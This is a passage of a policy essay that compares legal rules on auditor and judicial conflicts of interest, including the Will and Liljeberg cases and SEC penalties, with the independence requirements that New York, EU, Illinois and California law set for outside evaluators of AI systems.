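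Sometimes every available reviewer has a conflict of interest. In *United States v. Will* (1980), 13 federal judges sued because Congress had cancelled pay rises due to them in four successive years. The Constitution forbids Congress to reduce a judge's pay. Every federal judge stood to gain if the 13 won, but the Supreme Court heard the case under the rule of necessity, which it traced to an English case of 1430. The Court held that section 455, the recusal law, had not abolished the rule.

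The justices ruled for the judges on the two years in which the pay rise had already taken effect when the cancellation became law, and against them on the other two. That mixed result is mildly reassuring, but the Court still decided both whether the rule applied and what the judges were owed.

The rule of necessity covers only cases in which nobody else can decide. AI companies and evaluators could be tempted to stretch it because so few people can assess an advanced model, but that shortage only makes the alternatives slower or less expert. If three organisations can do an assessment and one is negotiating a merger with the developer, the other two should do it, even if they know the system less well.

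### Inspecting the reviewers

An inspector can look for ties that a reviewer left out of her declaration, and for signs that she did the review badly. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Its staff choose some of each firm's audits and examine the files.

Inspectors need to be independent too. KPMG hired former staff of the Board and obtained confidential lists of the audits it planned to inspect. KPMG employees then revised some of the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm agreed to pay the SEC a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams. The inspections depended on firms not knowing in advance which audits the Board would choose, and staff who left the Board for a firm it inspected could disclose them.

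Inspectors have a legal right to enter sites in some industries, such as nuclear power, banking and meat production (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*). Embedded evaluators at AI companies have no such right. Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board, and eventually to a government body if the board and others fail to act. They also suggest contractual cooling-off periods for embedded staff, though mainly to protect the company's secrets.

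*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate body to decide which evaluators qualify and to check that they still do. If a company disputed an evaluator's technical finding, a panel of other approved evaluators who had no part in the original work would examine it. They would be paid from a reserve in a common fund, so neither side would hire them. An arbitrator would settle disputes over access.

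This would improve on letting the developer and evaluator argue in private. But the panel's members might still come from the same small circle as the evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues themselves cite a warning that many evaluators share social networks and schools of thought with the companies' staff.

### A penalty for 200 audits

The SEC can punish auditors who break its independence rules. In September 2023 it sued the accounting firm Prager Metis over clauses in the contracts for more than 200 audits, reviews and examinations between 2017 and 2020. Clients promised in these clauses to cover certain costs if somebody sued the firm over its work. The SEC holds that an auditor with this protection is not independent, because she has less to lose if she is careless.

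The firm settled in September 2024 without admitting or denying the findings. It agreed to pay a $1 million penalty and give up $205,000 in fees and interest, which comes to at most about $6,000 for each piece of work. It paid years after investors had received the reports. The firm paid a further $745,000 in a separate case about its audits of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

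Penalties of that size would not deter a firm that thought it was unlikely to be caught. Larger penalties would help, but regulators might be reluctant to impose a very large one, especially when clients have few other firms to turn to. The SEC did not have to prove that the clauses had corrupted any audit, which makes such cases much easier to bring. An AI evaluator could likewise lose her registration for failing to disclose a job offer, even if nobody can show that the offer changed her report.

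### Reopening a finished decision

A person who lost because of a reviewer's conflict of interest may need the decision reopened, since punishing the reviewer doesn't help them. *Liljeberg v. Health Services Acquisition Corp.* (1988) is the leading US case on when a court should reopen a judgment after learning that the judge had a conflict.

Health Services and John Liljeberg both claimed to own a company that was planning a hospital in Kenner, Louisiana. Judge Robert Collins tried the case without a jury and ruled for Liljeberg. Collins was also a trustee of Loyola University, which was negotiating to sell Liljeberg land for the hospital. Loyola would gain from the deal, which depended largely on Liljeberg winning. Collins had been at board meetings that discussed the deal, but said he had forgotten about it by the time of the trial. About a week after he entered judgment, papers for a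 board meeting reminded him. He went to the meeting and told neither party about Loyola's interest.

Health Services found out about ten months after it had lost its appeal, and asked the courts to throw out the judgment. The Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four. It held that a judge can violate section 455(a) without knowing about the conflict, because the question is whether a reasonable person would doubt his impartiality. It did not make every violation a reason to start again. A court should consider three things:

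- the risk of injustice to the parties in the case
- the risk that refusing to reopen it will lead to injustice in other cases
- the risk that the public will lose confidence in the courts

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, thought it made no sense to say a judge should have withdrawn over something he didn't know, and he worried about disturbing final judgments. His first point is somewhat persuasive about the trial itself, but much weaker about the days after Collins read the board papers, when he could still have told the parties. The majority pointed out that another two-day hearing then would have been far less trouble than the years of litigation that followed.

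A court can cancel a judgment and have other judges rehear the case, as the Supreme Court did with the appeal ruling in *Williams v. Pennsylvania*. Cancelling an AI evaluation achieves less once the model has been released. If a company releases a model in March and someone discovers in October that the evaluator had been about to join the company, a new evaluator can repeat the tests, and the company can withdraw the model from its own servers. But it can't undo any harm the model has done or recall copies people have downloaded. Checking reviewers' ties beforehand therefore matters more for an AI release than for most trials.

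### What AI laws require of an independent reviewer

Several laws now require or regulate outside reviews of AI systems. New York City's Local Law 144 requires software that screens job applicants or candidates for promotion to have had a bias audit in the year before an employer uses it. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These audits cover, among other things, how the services handle risks from recommendation algorithms. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act, and Appendix 3.5 of the code deals with outside evaluators of the most advanced models.

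Illinois passed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in 2026. Its audit rule applies to "large frontier developers", which have over $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In September 2026, California passed SB 813, which creates a state designation for expert "independent verification organizations", and AB 1405, which regulates AI auditors more generally.

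| Law | Ties that disqualify a reviewer | Time limits on ties | Who pays | Sanction | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | Part in using, developing or distributing the tool; job with, or financial interest in, the employer or vendor | No limit for work on the tool; jobs and financial interests count only during the audit | Not specified | Employer: up to $500 for a first violation, up to $1,500 for later ones | Enforced from July 2023 |
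| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Conflicts of interest with the platform, including related non-audit services | 12 months before and after the audit for those services; at most 10 consecutive years as auditor | Platform, but not by result | Platform: up to 6% of worldwide turnover | August 2023 for the first platforms |
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3.5 | Dependence on the developer or control by it | None fixed | Not specified | None in the code; AI Act fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | AI Act duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
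| Illinois SB 315 | Financial interest of the auditor in the developer, or the reverse | None apparent | Developer, but not by result | Developer: up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Operational or management dependence on the assessed party, or control by it | None in the statute | Assessed party may pay, but not by result | Verifier: suspension or loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
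| California AB 1405 | Interests or relationships likely to impair independence; auditing one's own work; seeking a job with the client during the audit | 12 months for former staff who had a material part in the subject | Client may pay a reasonable fee | Auditor: removal from the registry and referral for enforcement | January 2029 |

Suppose an evaluator left a developer's safety team eight months ago and now works for an audit firm. Under AB 1405, she can't audit the safeguards she helped to run, but the 12-month rule doesn't stop her from auditing a part of the company she had nothing to do with. Illinois seems to allow both audits if she has no remaining financial interest in the company. Under Local Law 144, someone who helped to build a hiring tool can never audit it, but a colleague who never worked on the tool can audit it even if they left the vendor last week.

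Most of these definitions draw on the participation and subordination tests. None of the six has a specific rule on friends. AB 1405's general clause on relationships could cover a close friendship, but someone would have to show that the friendship would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence. None of the definitions restricts private conversations between reviewers and makers.

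### Job offers and accountants in California

The Californian law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) forbids individual auditors to seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while working on the audit. This rule would address a problem that arose at METR, where an evaluator helped assess Anthropic while discussing a job with the company, but the law would probably not have covered that assessment. It applies to audits of controls that a company needs to comply with state law, and METR was measuring how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research.

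Earlier versions also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The legislature dropped this ban, so an auditor can apply to the client as soon as she signs her report. An auditor who plans to do that has nearly as much reason to be lenient as one who is already negotiating a job there. A shorter ban, perhaps six months, would have been better than none, although it could make auditors, who are already scarce, harder to recruit.

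AB 1405 treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its standards if they follow their profession's own independence rules. Complaints that the state upholds against accountants go to the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates them under its existing procedures. This is reasonable because accountants have much more experience with independence rules than AI evaluators do, but two firms doing the same AI audit could face different rules on matters such as past employment.

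For other auditors, the state agency that keeps the registry may investigate when it receives a report of a violation. Before removing an auditor from the registry, the agency must give the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law protects auditors' employees who report violations, but it doesn't require routine inspections like those of accounting firms, so a conflict that nobody reports will probably go undetected.

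### Designated verifiers in California

SB 813 leaves most of the detail to a state agency, which must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether a verifier is free from the assessed company's control and manages its conflicts of interest. The company may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each year, designated verifiers must also report funding changes that could affect their independence.

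The agency has to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know what makes a test useful, but they would help write the criteria for people who may later judge their employers. The agency could use their advice on technical methods and leave the rules on conflicts of interest to others.

No developer has to hire a designated verifier, so the law's effect depends on whether developers benefit from hiring one. Under an early version, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim showed otherwise. That would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in such a lawsuit but doesn't settle it, which seems a better balance.

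### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois requires the audit, whereas SB 813 lets the developer decide whether to have one. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer can't make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. An auditor partly owned by a rival developer would seem to pass this test. An auditor whose main donors are the developer's employees would seem to pass too, though a court might read "financial interest" more broadly.

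The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including its duty to follow its own published safety framework. If a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and then skips a test, the auditor should report it. But the developer chooses the thresholds in its framework, so an auditor who considers a threshold dangerously high may still have to report that the developer complied.

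Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, may therefore have to judge an audit without the passages the developer removed. He may be able to get the full report in a lawsuit, but would first need a reason to suspect a problem.

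The maximum Illinois fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of any company covered by the audit rule. Under the EU platform law, which limits fines to 6 per cent of revenue, a company with $500 million in revenue could owe up to $30 million. Bad publicity may worry an AI developer more than the Illinois fine.

New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, originally had a similar audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry.

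### Exceptions in the EU code

Under Appendix 3.5 of the code, developers who have signed it must have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (quoted by Charnock and colleagues). A developer is exempt if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It is also exempt if it searched early and still couldn't appoint anyone suitable, for example after keeping a public call open for 20 working days. In that case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

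Both exceptions seem reasonable. Testing a minor update as thoroughly as a new model would waste the time of scarce evaluators, and a developer may not be able to find qualified ones. But the developer is the first to decide whether its own model is as safe as the earlier one, and whether the evaluators who answered its call are good enough. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can question those decisions afterwards.

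The exception for a failed search also gives developers little reason to offer evaluators attractive terms. If a company offers two weeks of access and no right to publish, the best evaluators may refuse, and the company can then report that it found nobody. The AI Office could prevent this by asking what terms the company offered.

### Other proposals and the White House accord

Kalkar and colleagues list several other American measures. Connecticut has begun a pilot with up to five approved verifiers, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. A bill in Ohio would require verifiers to be independent of the whole AI industry, which would prevent rival developers from owning them. In Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act would require verifiers licensed through the Department of Commerce to assess very large developers every six months.

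A draft federal law called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act also provides for assessments twice a year, but it would protect verifiers from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. This protection would be similar to what Prager Metis got from its clients. Verifiers may need some protection from developers who sue over an unfavourable report, but the draft would also protect a verifier who carelessly passed a dangerous model.

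In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, though Trump called it "morally binding".

### What enforcement has shown so far

The Illinois audits and the Californian registry have not started yet, so most of the evidence comes from New York City. Student investigators for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling candidates about the software.

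The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Many may not have used such software, and the law covers only tools that replace a human decision or weigh very heavily in it. Employers judge for themselves whether a tool meets that definition. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or was exempt.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed people who carried out or worked on these audits. They concluded that the law had also not made clear enough who counted as an independent auditor, so auditors, software vendors and employers had to work it out among themselves. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, considers the law too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much.

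In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city had enforced the law. The city's consumer protection department relied mostly on complaints and had received only two in two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline about hiring software did not reach the right department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

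Some of those 17 may turn out to be lawful, but the difference is too large to ignore. Job applicants rarely know that software rejected them, so they have little reason to complain. Members of the public are even less likely to know that an AI auditor had a conflict of interest, so California's plan to investigate auditors when somebody reports them may work poorly. Random checks would find more problems, as they did in Gujarat.

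In 2026, the EU's AI Office was still working out what independence should mean. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, tentatively on 15 July, about the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators under the code. The Office does not appear to have published an outcome by early December. It had been able to fine developers under the AI Act since August, but they still had no detailed official test of whether their evaluators were independent.
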